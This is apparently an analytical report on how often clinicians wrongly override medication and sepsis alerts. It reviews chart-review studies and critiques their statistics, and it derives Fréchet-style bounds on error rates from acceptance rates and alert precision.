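*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* is a fairly typical chart review from 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals, where software warned prescribers about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. From 2009 to 2011, prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 kidney alerts (78.2%).

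The researchers first sampled 300 overrides from prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney alerts in the three years. Two hundred came from the 25 of these prescribers who overrode most often, and 100 came from the others.

Six clinicians then wrote rules for what counted as an appropriate override. They tested the rules on 50 overrides and revised them until they agreed on more than 90% of cases. Under the final rules, a reviewer first looked at the patient's kidney function over six months, because a single low result may be temporary. The reviewer then searched the notes for evidence supporting the prescriber's stated reason, and finally checked the medication history for signs that the prescriber had already tried a substitute.

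A researcher extracted relevant facts from each chart, a physician reviewed every case, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. The reviewers excluded 11 overrides, including four in which someone later cancelled the drug. Of the remaining 289, they judged 85 (29.4%) appropriate. In most of those 85, the patient's kidney function had dropped temporarily or was close to the drug's threshold.

Other types of alert need other rules. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* gives examples from intensive care:

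| Type of alert | When reviewers called an override inappropriate |
|---|---|
| Allergy | The patient had the recorded allergy, the reaction involved the immune system, the patient had not tolerated the drug since, and nobody was desensitising the patient to it |
| Kidney dose | The patient had poor kidney function and the prescriber had not adjusted the dose for it |
| Overdose | No published evidence supported the dose, even allowing for the patient's condition |
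| Weight | The drug's dose depends on weight, and the prescriber ignored the weight or used it wrongly |
| Interaction | The combination put the patient at risk of the harm in the warning, however rare |

Some of the difference between alert types in these studies comes from the rules for judging overrides, because there are far more grounds for counting an override as appropriate under the allergy rule than under the interaction rule.

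Reviewers usually report their agreement as kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance. Kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of overrides and the two agree on 90% of cases. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of cases, so kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69.

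Poly and colleagues report high kappas, from 0.79 to 0.97, so the reviewers applied their rules consistently. Consistency is only weak evidence that the rules were right, especially when a team had revised them until its members agreed.

### Clinics and hospital wards

Reviewers in Nanji's outpatient study also checked the charts for 600 overrides and judged 53% appropriate. According to Poly's tables, the share judged appropriate was 92% for allergy alerts and 82% for duplicate-drug alerts, but 12% for kidney alerts.

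Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, did the same for a 793-bed teaching hospital and found about 60% of overrides appropriate. Poly's tables give 98% for duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts and 62% for interaction alerts. All three are above the overall figure, so the combined rate for the other alert types must be below it. Those alerts concerned kidney function, the patient's age and the hospital's list of preferred drugs.

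The two outpatient figures for kidney alerts, 12% and 29.4%, are hard to reconcile. Both studies covered clinics in the same health system from 2009 to 2011, and their override rates for kidney alerts were almost identical (78.0% and 78.2%). Karen Nanji was even the reviewing physician in the kidney study. The teams probably drew on many of the same alerts, but they took different samples and may have used different rules, either of which could explain a gap this large.

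The kidney study also tested whether the prescribers who override most often have the worst judgement. The 25 frequent overriders dismissed 95.0% of their alerts and the others in the sample dismissed 78.9%, but reviewers approved similar shares of their overrides (28.4% and 31.6%). If the sampled overrides were typical, the frequent overriders made about 68 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts and the others made about 54, mainly because the frequent overriders dismissed more alerts.

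The type of prescription mattered more. Reviewers approved about 35% of overrides on renewals but only about 5% on new prescriptions. A prescriber renewing a drug has some evidence that it is safe if the patient has taken it for years with stable kidney function.

### The range by alert type

Poly and colleagues summarise the share of appropriate overrides for five types of alert. Three of the ranges in their summary don't match the study results in their own table.

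| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides, summary | Appropriate overrides, table of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 63.4% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| Interaction | 0% to 95% | 0% to 84% |
| Dose | 43.9% to 88.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Geriatric (drugs risky for older patients) | 14.3% to 57% | 14.3% to 57% |
| Kidney | 27% to 87.5% | 12% to 87.5% |

The 63.4% and the 95% both appear in the table as override rates, so somebody probably copied them from the wrong column.

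Even the corrected range for interactions is doubtful at the lower end. The 0% comes from the 15 intensive care overrides in which clinicians had called the warning inaccurate. The next lowest figure, 12% from Nanji's outpatient study, may be another copying error, because it matches that study's figure for kidney alerts and Slight and colleagues found 68.2% in the same health system during the same years. Two more low figures, 59.6% for an emergency department and 40.4% for general wards, come from a single study and add up to 100%, so they could be two parts of one total rather than rates of appropriateness. Without these four figures, the range for interactions narrows to between 62% and 84%.

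The wide range for kidney alerts seems to be real, and it has a lot to do with software. In intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, reviewers approved 27% of kidney-alert overrides from 2009 to 2011 and 87.5% from 2016 to 2017. Between those periods, the hospital replaced its home-grown record system, whose alerts it had tailored over many years, with a commercial one. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found much higher rates of both alerts and overrides in the commercial system.

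About half of the kidney-alert overrides in the later study involved electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old system had shown no alerts. These warnings were mostly unimportant, and clinicians were right to dismiss them. The new system gave clinicians many more bad alerts to override, so the rise from 27% to 87.5% probably doesn't mean that their judgement improved.

In the same intensive care units, clinicians overrode only 2.3% of geriatric alerts, and reviewers judged just 14.3% of the overrides they checked to be appropriate. For interaction alerts, clinicians overrode 91.9%, and reviewers judged 82% of the checked overrides appropriate. Although a larger share of the geriatric overrides was inappropriate, there were only about two inappropriate overrides per 100 geriatric alerts, compared with about 17 per 100 interaction alerts, assuming the checked overrides were typical of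 their type.

The lowest and highest approval rates for dose alert overrides, 43.9% and 88.8%, also come from these units, and from overlapping months. The lower rate is based on 41 overrides, most of them for benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. Eighteen of the 41 orders included a hold parameter, an instruction to withhold the drug if, for example, the patient's blood pressure is low. The reviewers also approved 18 overrides, so they may have required a hold parameter for approval.

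The higher figure comes from *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018), whose reviewers approved all 70 overrides for lorazepam, a benzodiazepine. Reviewers in the smaller study rejected 23 of 41 overrides. Only 18 of the 41 were for drugs other than lorazepam, so at least five of the rejected overrides were for lorazepam. The two studies did not select the same dose alerts, so the orders may have differed, but the reviewers could plausibly have reached opposite verdicts on the same decision about the same drug.

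### Harm after an override

An inappropriate override may not hurt anyone, and a patient can react badly to a drug that the doctor had good reason to prescribe. Some of the intensive care studies therefore looked for adverse drug events, injuries caused by a medicine.

Reviewers found few injuries after overrides. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care unit* (2017), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts that identified seven adverse drug events. These events were more likely after inappropriate overrides, but seven are too few to measure by how much. In the comparison of the commercial and home-grown systems, reviewers checked 43 overrides of "contraindicated" interactions, combinations that the software classed as ones to avoid, and found no injuries.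 With only 43 cases, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Wong, Rehr and colleagues studied high-dose alerts in six intensive care units, where clinicians overrode 1,418 of 1,525 alerts (93.0%). A pharmacist and a research assistant judged every override rather than a small sample, and approved 1,259 (88.8%), including all 262 for insulin infusions. The software used dose limits that nobody had adapted for intensive care, and many of its alerts concerned infusions that followed the hospital's own guidelines.

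Two reviewers who did not know these verdicts then decided whether patients had suffered an injury related to the alert.

| | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 1,259 | 159 |
| Patient received the drug | 791 | 20 |
| Adverse drug events | 10 | 1 |
| Events per 100 overrides in which the patient received the drug | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Events per 100 overrides | 0.8 | 0.6 |

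The counts don't support Wong and colleagues' conclusion that inappropriate overrides carried a fourfold risk, or their reported p-value below 0.001. The 5.0 is one patient out of 20, and Fisher's exact test, the method they name, gives a p-value of about 0.24. The single event was also only a "possible" one. A patient with a kidney injury became confused while taking an antibiotic at a dose the prescriber had not reduced, and the illness itself might have caused the confusion.

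The paper describes its rates as events per 100 overridden alerts, but they are events per 100 overrides after which the patient received the drug. Dividing by all overrides removes the difference between inappropriate and appropriate overrides, because patients received the drug after only 13% of the inappropriate ones, compared with 63% of the appropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers themselves caught many of the wrong doses. If so, an override can be an error and still do no harm, because someone corrects it before the patient gets the drug.

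They also cite an earlier study of 2,448 overrides of five types of alert in the same units. It found up to six times the risk of injury after inappropriate overrides, with 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones, again counting only patients who received the drug. That study is stronger evidence because it found 56 injuries, although reviewers judged that the drug had only possibly caused 52 of them.

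Even so, the sixfold figure may exaggerate the effect of the overrides. In 36 of the 56 cases, the injury was a prolonged QT interval, a finding on a heart tracing that indicates a risk of dangerous rhythms. The study counted any interval above 500 milliseconds as an injury, even without symptoms. The reviewers considered the patient's QT interval before treatment when they judged the override. Patients who already had a long interval were probably more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to pass 500 milliseconds even without the new drug.

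The reported rates imply that roughly three-quarters of the injuries followed appropriate overrides, because those were much more common. Counting injuries is therefore a poor way to find inappropriate overrides.

### An emergency department where reviewers checked both responses

All of these reviews covered only overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) also covered alerts that the log recorded as not overridden. It examined passive alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul, where the software produced 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders between August 2019 and June 2020.

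Park and colleagues chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. For each drug, they took ten alerts logged as overridden and up to ten logged as not overridden, for totals of 200 and 182. They left out interaction alerts, along with dose alerts for which the right dose was hard to establish.

A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the charts and judged whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor's response was appropriate.

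| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Could not decide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert relevant** | 13 (followed) | 15 (overridden) | 0 | 28 |
| **Alert irrelevant** | 340 (overridden) | 8 | 6 | 354 |
| **Total** | 353 | 23 | 6 | 382 |

The doctors responded appropriately to 353 of the 382 alerts, or 92.4%, but they wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, or 54%. The 92.4% figure is high because 93% of the alerts were irrelevant and the doctors overrode nearly all of those. A doctor who ignored every alert would have responded appropriately 354 times, one more than these doctors did.

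Because there were only 28 relevant alerts, the 95% confidence interval for the 54% is wide, from about 36% to 70%. The eight inappropriate responses to irrelevant alerts appear to be wrong acceptances, since Park and colleagues do not count them as overrides. The probability of a wrong acceptance is then about 2%, or 4% if all six undecidable cases were also wrong acceptances.

Chart review also raised the override rate, from 52% in the log (200 of 382 alerts) to 92.9% (355). The reviewers must therefore have reclassified at least 155 (85%) of the 182 alerts that the log recorded as not overridden. The main reason was that doctors had removed an order after the alert and then entered it again. Park and colleagues counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

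The 48-hour rule may include too many cases. A patient's condition can change considerably in two days in an emergency department, and a second doctor might order the same drug for a new reason. This seems unlikely to account for most of the 155 cases, but the published counts don't separate a re-entry after one minute from a new order the next day.

In this department, logged acceptance was also almost useless as a sign of a good alert. Reviewers found 14 relevant alerts among the 200 logged as overridden (7.0%) and 14 among the 182 logged as not overridden (7.7%).

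### How far the results can be trusted

The sample behind the Seoul percentages differs from the department's alerts as a whole in several ways. Park and colleagues chose frequently overridden alerts because they expected them to be less relevant, so 7.3% probably underestimates alert precision for the whole system. The 20 drugs produced about 44% of all the alerts. Among them, one with 271 alerts contributed almost as many cases to the review as one with 2,125.

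The reviewers' definition of relevance is also a problem, because it required an alert to suit the patient's condition and to have helped the doctor with the prescription. Taken literally, the second requirement would exclude any alert that a doctor wrongly ignored, but the reviewers classed 15 such alerts as relevant. They may have counted alerts that could have helped.

Agreement among the Seoul reviewers, measured by kappa, was much lower than in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected. Kappa was 0.47 for the relevance of the alert and 0.28 for the response. These values are low partly because kappa measures only agreement beyond chance. If two reviewers each approve 92.4% of responses, they would agree on about 86% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 would correspond to agreement on about 90%.

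That still leaves about 38 disagreements in 382 cases, more than the 23 responses that the group called inappropriate. The same calculation for relevance gives about 27 disagreements, compared with 28 alerts judged relevant. The reviewers resolved these cases by discussion, but another group could easily have settled on 20 relevant alerts, or 40. The finding that most alerts were irrelevant would hold either way, but the 54% depends on the cases that were hardest to judge.

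The high kappas elsewhere may not be comparable. Wong and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87 and raw agreement of 88.0% for high-dose alerts. If reviewers were giving a yes-or-no verdict, 88% agreement would mean a kappa of at most about 0.76, and with 88.8% of overrides approved it would be around 0.40. Perhaps the figures measure agreement on which of many criteria applied to each override, in which case reviewers may have agreed on the verdict more than 88% of the time. Either way, the gap between Boston and Seoul is hard to interpret from the kappas alone.

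Reviewers seldom check accepted alerts, which is a more basic limit. Reviewing overrides alone can estimate the share that were correct, but not the probability of a wrong override, which also depends on the number of correct acceptances (cell A in the four-cell table). Many of the samples also came from unusual prescribers, such as the 62 frequent overriders in the study by Slight and colleagues, so even the share of correct overrides may not apply to a whole hospital.

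Wong and colleagues judged every high-dose override and found 159 inappropriate. Clinicians accepted another 107 high-dose alerts. If all 107 acceptances were correct, clinicians overrode 159 of 266 correct alerts, or 60%. If some acceptances were wrong, the share is higher. Clinicians in these units therefore overrode at least 60% of the correct alerts, even though reviewers approved 88.8% of their overrides. Reviewing a sample of the accepted alerts would have narrowed the range between 60% and 100%.

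## What can be calculated from an acceptance rate alone?

An acceptance rate by itself puts no limit on how many mistakes clinicians made. If clinicians accept 10% of alerts, anywhere from none to all of their responses could be errors. If the hospital also knows its alert precision, it can calculate the lowest and highest possible number of errors, which are sometimes close enough to be useful. The calculations below are original to this report and don't come from the alert studies, although the idea behind them dates from the nineteenth century.

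### The share of responses that were errors

Let a be the share of alerts that clinicians accepted, p the alert precision, and x the share of alerts that were both right and accepted. The log gives a and a chart review can estimate p, but x is unknown. The rest of the four-cell table follows by subtraction:

| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | x | p − x | p |
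| **Advice wrong** | a − x | 1 − a − p + x | 1 − p |
| **Total** | a | 1 − a | 1 |

The errors are the wrong overrides, p − x, and the wrong acceptances, a − x. Together they make up a + p − 2x of all alerts.

The share of alerts that were both right and accepted, x, can't exceed the share accepted, a, or the share that were right, p, so x is at most min(a, p). If a and p add up to more than 1, some alerts must be both right and accepted. For example, if clinicians accept 70% of alerts and 60% are right, at least 30% must be both. Since x also can't be negative, it is at least max(0, a + p − 1).

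The error share, a + p − 2x, is lowest when x is as large as possible, where it equals |a − p|, the difference between the acceptance rate and the precision. It is highest when x is as small as possible, where it equals min(a + p, 2 − a − p).

The two invented hospitals from the start both had an acceptance rate of 10%. In the first, 10% of the advice was right, so the error share had to be between 0% and 20%, and it was 4%. In the second, 60% of the advice was right, so the error share had to be between 50% and 70%, and it was 54%. If its precision figure was correct, the second hospital could have known that at least half of its clinicians' responses were errors without anyone judging individual responses.

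The gap between the limits is twice the smallest of a, 1 − a, p and 1 − p. If a hospital's override rate is 90%, the gap is therefore at most 20 percentage points, but where that range falls depends on the precision.

The acceptance rate a places no limits on the error rate unless p, the proportion of alerts that were correct, is also known. If p equals a, clinicians may have accepted all the correct alerts and overridden all the wrong ones, making no errors. If p equals 1 − a, they may have done the reverse, making an error every time. The log is the same in both cases. An analyst therefore needs outside evidence about whether the advice was correct, such as the patient's later diagnosis for a sepsis alert.

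### Wrong overrides and wrong acceptances

The two kinds of error have different denominators, so they need separate limits. The wrong-override rate is (p − x) / p and the wrong-acceptance rate is (a − x) / (1 − p). Using the largest and smallest x again gives:

| Rate | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong overrides, as a share of right advice | max(0, 1 − a/p) | min(1, (1 − a)/p) |
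| Wrong acceptances, as a share of wrong advice | max(0, (a − p)/(1 − p)) | min(1, a/(1 − p)) |

The lower limit for wrong overrides is above zero only when more alerts are right than clinicians accept. Doctors in the two Riyadh hospitals accepted 4.8% of alerts. If 20% of the alerts were right, the doctors must have overridden at least 76% of the right ones, even if every alert they accepted was right. If only 4% were right, they could have accepted all of the right ones.

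Another way to see the problem is to write the acceptance rate as an equation. Let h be the share of right advice that clinicians accept and f the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

a = p·h + (1 − p)·f

Even if a hospital knows a and p exactly, it has one equation with two unknowns, the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. If the overall acceptance rate and precision are both 10%, clinicians might be accepting 80% of right advice and about 2% of wrong advice, which would be impressive, or 10% of each, as they would if they chose at random. The equation holds in both cases, so the hospital can't use it to tell good judgement from guessing.

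### A test on the Seoul counts

The emergency department study by Park and colleagues is one of the few that allow these limits to be compared with an actual error count, because its reviewers judged both the alerts and the responses. After the chart review, 27 of 382 alerts counted as accepted and 28 as relevant. On these totals alone, anywhere from 0 to 27 alerts could have been both, so there could have been between 1 and 55 errors. The comparison below counts the six undecidable responses as errors.

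| | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Reviewers' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Wrong overrides, as a share of relevant alerts | 4% | 100% | 54% |
| Wrong acceptances, as a share of irrelevant alerts | 0% | 7.6% | 4.0% |

The two totals are enough to show that errors made up at most 14% of responses and that wrong acceptances were uncommon. They are almost no help in estimating how often doctors overrode relevant advice, which is the more worrying error.

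The lower limit for wrong overrides is also sensitive to a few cases. Leaving out the six undecidable charts gives 21 accepted alerts out of 376. The number of errors could then be anywhere from 7 to 49, and the reviewers found 23. The lowest possible wrong-override rate rises from 4% to 25%.

The precision figure is uncertain too, since the reviewers often disagreed about which alerts were relevant. Using a range for p allows for this. Manski (2020), in *Bounding the Predictive Values of COVID-19 Antibody Tests*, did something similar for the chance that a person had been infected, given their test result. That chance depends on how common the infection is, which was very uncertain, so he calculated a range of answers from a credible range of infection rates. If the Seoul department had from 20 to 40 relevant alerts, there could have been between 0 and 67 errors, and the wrong-override rate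 could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

A wrong value for a is a more serious problem. The department's log missed re-entered orders, and using its 182 acceptances gives limits of 154 and 210 errors. The reviewers' count of 29 is far below that range. Before calculating any limits, an analyst should therefore correct the acceptance rate to reflect what clinicians finally did.

### Why a larger log doesn't help

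Economists call this kind of problem partial identification. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) defines a quantity as partially identified if the data and assumptions rule out some of its possible values but leave more than one. He distinguishes this from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. Only better data, not a larger sample, can reduce an identification problem.

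The ten US sites with 3.1 million interaction alerts had a combined acceptance rate of 9%. That rate has almost no sampling error, but it is consistent with any error share unless the precision of the alerts is known. A chart review of a few hundred alerts would help narrow the range by estimating precision, which another 3 million log rows would not do.

The inequalities for x are known as Fréchet limits, after the mathematician who in 1951 studied what can be inferred about a joint distribution from two separate distributions. Manski traces the idea to George Boole in 1854. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) gives the general form, in which two events with separate probabilities u and v have a joint probability that must lie between max(u + v − 1, 0) and min(u, v). Replacing u and v with a and p gives the limits for alerts.

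A range from 4% to 100% is wide, but Manski argues that a wide range accurately describes what the evidence can support, and that researchers often hide this by making assumptions they can't defend. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference. The statistician William Cochran was more critical of an early version of this approach for surveys with missing answers. He had helped to propose the worst-case calculations in 1954, but by 1977 he thought they produced values too large to be useful.

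Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes a practical compromise in which the analyst first finds the range that the data alone allow, then adds assumptions and reports how each one changes the range. Readers who reject an assumption can go back to the wider range.

### Assumptions about clinicians' judgement

For most alerts, it seems reasonable to assume that doctors accept right advice at least as often as wrong advice, so that h is at least as large as f. In Seoul, this assumption barely narrows the limits, lowering the highest possible number of errors from 55 to 51 and the highest possible wrong-override rate from 100% to 93%.

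A stronger assumption specifies how well doctors tell right advice from wrong. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) uses this kind of assumption to estimate how many people had COVID-19 when only some had taken a test. The user must specify limits on the test's accuracy and on how much infection raises the odds of getting tested. For alerts, the corresponding assumption would limit how much the odds of acceptance rise when the advice is right.

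| Assumption about the Seoul doctors | Possible errors | Possible wrong-override rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 55 | 4% to 100% |
| They accepted relevant alerts at least as often as irrelevant ones | 1 to 51 | 4% to 93% |
| Their odds of accepting were 5 to 50 times higher for relevant alerts | 23 to 41 | 43% to 75% |

The limits in the last row include the reviewers' results of 29 errors and 54%, but the row's apparent great improvement depends on choosing a good range, which is easy when the answer is available. In the reviewers' counts, the odds of acceptance were about 21 times higher for relevant alerts. An analyst who had guessed that they were 1.5 to 5 times higher would have calculated 43 to 49 errors, a narrow range that excludes the reviewers' count of 29.

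### Using more of the data

Splitting the alerts by type can narrow the limits without any assumption about judgement. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* shows that calculating Fréchet limits within groups and then combining them gives a tighter result. Here is an invented example with two types of alert:

| | Alerts | Accepted | Right | Possible errors |
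|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose alerts | 500 | 250 | 50 | 200 to 300 |
| Allergy alerts | 500 | 50 | 250 | 200 to 300 |
| Sum of the two types | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 400 to 600 |
| Calculated from the totals only | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 0 to 600 |

The totals are consistent with no errors, because 300 alerts were correct and clinicians accepted 300. The separate counts rule this out, since clinicians accepted at least 200 incorrect dose alerts and overrode at least 200 correct allergy alerts. Splitting the alerts by type helps a lot here because the type with the higher acceptance rate has the lower precision. If both types had the same acceptance rate and precision, splitting them would add no information. Splitting also requires a precision figure for each type, which means reviewing more charts.

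Reviewing only the overrides sets a minimum for the share of relevant alerts that doctors overrode. If the Seoul reviewers had read only the charts for the 355 overrides, they would have found 15 relevant alerts. None, some or all of the 27 accepted alerts could also have been relevant, so doctors overrode between 15 of 42 relevant alerts (36%) and 15 of 15 (100%). The 60% to 100% range for high-dose alerts in Boston comes from the same calculation. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) proves a related result for records that sometimes lack one of two measurements. It keeps the complete records as they are and applies Fréchet limits only to the incomplete ones.

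Filling the gap by assuming that the accepted alerts were right as often as the overridden ones can produce a large error. In Seoul, 48% of the accepted alerts were relevant but only 4% of the overridden ones were, so this assumption would have put the wrong-override rate at 93% instead of 54%. It is a version of the "missing at random" assumption, which Manski considers rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments.

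A more careful version assumes that cases with missing outcomes resemble those with known outcomes only when their recorded characteristics match. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses this assumption to get exact answers from partly missing outcomes, but gets only a range of possible answers when the decision maker may have seen information outside the record. This is usually the case in hospitals, because doctors can look at the patient.

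### Comparing wards or hospitals

One equation can't determine both h and f, the rates at which clinicians accept right and wrong advice, so an analyst might try to get a second equation from another ward. This works if the two wards have different alert precision but the same h and f.

Political scientists have long studied this method because votes pose the same problem. A precinct's results give a candidate's total vote share, and the census gives the share of residents who are Black, but neither shows how Black residents voted. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, write the vote share as the Black share of voters times the candidate's support among Black voters, plus the same product for other voters. The acceptance equation has the same form, with precision in place of the Black share. They also give the limits that Duncan and Davis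 published in 1953, which match the limits for wrong acceptances above.

Regression across many precincts can replace these limits with a single estimate, but that estimate can be badly wrong. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) uses the 1968 US presidential election as an example. In North Carolina, the segregationist candidate George Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations, although only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported supporting him in a survey. White voters in those counties were more likely to support him than white voters elsewhere, so the county pattern could be mistaken for Black support.

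Clinicians could easily create the same illusion by paying more attention to alerts where more of them are useful. Imagine two wards where clinicians accept 10% of wrong advice:

| | Ward 1 | Ward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert precision | 10% | 30% |
| Right advice accepted | 30% | 50% |
| Overall acceptance rate | 12% | 22% |

An analyst who knows only the precision and the overall acceptance rate, and assumes that clinicians on both wards behave alike, gets h = 57% and f = 7%. The estimated wrong-override rate is 43%, which is too low for both wards, because the true rates are 70% and 50%.

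Adding more wards doesn't solve this problem if attention rises with precision on all of them. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on election data with known answers, and all tended to overestimate how differently racial groups voted. Controlling for other characteristics helps only if it removes the link between a group's behaviour and its share of the population.

Jiang and colleagues had more success with a weaker assumption, that each group's behaviour can change linearly with its share of the population. They tested it on 459 datasets from fields such as public health and political science. In the datasets that passed their checks, the method narrowed the Duncan and Davis limits by about 45% on average, and the narrower limits contained the true value more than 97% of the time. The method might work for alerts, but it would need precision figures from many wards, and hospitals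 rarely have even one such figure.

### Finding mistakes from patients' outcomes

A hospital that links its alert log to later outcomes can test clinicians' decisions in another way. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed such a test for decisions that depend on predicting an outcome and applied it to New York City judges' pretrial release decisions. Researchers can see whether a released defendant later failed to appear in court, but not whether a detained defendant would have.

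Drug interaction alerts have a similar gap. If a doctor accepts a bleeding warning and cancels one of the two drugs, nobody learns whether the patient would have bled on both. The hospital can find that out only when the doctor overrides the warning and the patient takes both drugs.

Rambachan proves that researchers cannot test for mistakes in such data without further assumptions. A doctor may have noticed something at the bedside that made an apparently reckless override sensible, or may have been especially worried about leaving a particular patient untreated. Some explanation of this kind can fit any pattern of decisions. To rule out such explanations, researchers must assume that certain patient characteristics affect the risk of bleeding but not how bad the doctor considers each type of error. They must also limit what the missing outcomes could have been.

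Chance assignment of patients to doctors can supply those limits. Suppose that two doctors see similar patients and each receives 100 bleeding warnings. One overrides 90 of them, and 9 of those patients bleed. The 10 patients whose warnings this doctor accepted might or might not have bled on both drugs, so the total for such a group is between 9 and 19. The other doctor overrides 60 warnings, and 5 of those patients bleed. Among the 40 patients whose warnings she accepted, between 4 and 14 would therefore have bled on both drugs, or 10% to 35%. (This ignores chance differences between the two groups.)

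Now suppose all these patients had normal kidney function, and that 40% of her patients with poor kidney function bled after she overrode their warnings. She overrode warnings for patients at 40% risk while accepting them for patients at no more than 35%. If she considers a bleed equally bad in both groups, she would have done better to accept more warnings in the riskier group and fewer in the other. Using this kind of comparison, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the New York judges made systematic prediction mistakes. That figure doesn't give the proportion of decisions that were wrong, and the test can't identify which decisions were errors.

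An experiment can measure a change in the error rate even when the rate itself is unknown. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly selected the cases in which a judge would see a computer's bail recommendation. They considered two kinds of error. A judge could release someone without cash bail who then misbehaved, or require cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Only the first kind can be observed directly. The number of errors of the second kind is the number of people who would have behaved well if released without cash bail, minus the number who were released that way and did behave well. The number who would have behaved well is unknown, but randomisation makes it, on average, the same share of cases with and without the recommendation, so it cancels when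 one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judges' decisions, though how often the judges were wrong remained unknown.

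## What do the logs of sepsis alerts show?

A drug-alert log contains no outcome to compare with the clinician's response. For a sepsis alert, a hospital can search its records afterwards to judge whether the patient developed sepsis. In a log covering five US hospitals, clinicians' responses differed from that later judgment for about a quarter of the patients they assessed. Working out how many of those differences were mistakes is much harder, because clinicians' own treatment decisions help determine which patients count as septic.

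In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages the patient's organs. Antibiotics and fluids help more the earlier they start, but the early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse or confusion, have many other causes. Some hospitals therefore use software that flags patients at high risk, sometimes only with a passive icon on the patient list.

### Five hospitals and 31,591 flagged visits

In the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, a clinician who clicks the alert icon sees the data behind the alert and a question about whether the patient currently has sepsis. The clinician confirms the alert by answering yes or dismisses it by answering no.

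*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports two years of clinicians' responses to TREWS sepsis alerts at three community and two academic hospitals. TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them. Clinicians entered a response for 89% of the flagged visits, but for only 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the visits they evaluated.

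The acceptance rate depends on how the alert's advice is interpreted. If the advice is "assess this patient for sepsis", clinicians accepted it 89% of the time, because dismissing an alert after considering it counts as following the advice. The tool's developers measured adoption this way. If the advice is "this patient has sepsis", clinicians accepted 38% of the alerts they answered, or 34% of all alerts. Only this second interpretation can be checked against a diagnosis, so confirmations count as acceptances below and dismissals as overrides.

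An answer rate of 89% is unusually high for an icon that nobody has to click. Henry and colleagues put the usual response rate for such systems at 6% to 45%. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026), an opinion article, cites a health system where staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts from a sepsis model made by Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems. Some of the difference may arise because the 89% includes answers that clinicians entered many hours after the alert.

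Henry and colleagues also treat the 38% as a measure of precision when they compare it with studies of rule-based sepsis alerts, in which fewer than 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. But the 38% is the share of patients whom clinicians believed to be septic. By the later diagnosis, 25% of the visits that TREWS flagged involved sepsis, which is still better than 20% but by a much smaller margin. The hospital where they interviewed clinicians had previously used its own rule-based alert, but no records of those alerts were available for a direct comparison.

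### Comparing the clicks with later diagnoses

A later search of the records identified 9,805 visits with sepsis, of which TREWS had flagged 8,033. Clinicians confirmed the alert in 5,388 of the flagged visits, or 71% of the septic visits they evaluated. That percentage is enough to fill in an approximate four-cell table.

| | Confirmed | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Later labelled septic** | 5,388 | about 2,200 | about 7,600 |
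| **Not labelled septic** | 5,256 | about 15,400 | about 20,600 |
| **Total** | 10,644 | 17,599 | 28,243 |

The figures 5,388, 10,644 and 28,243 come from the hospitals' data. The other figures are calculated, and the approximate ones could be off by about 50 because the 71% is rounded.

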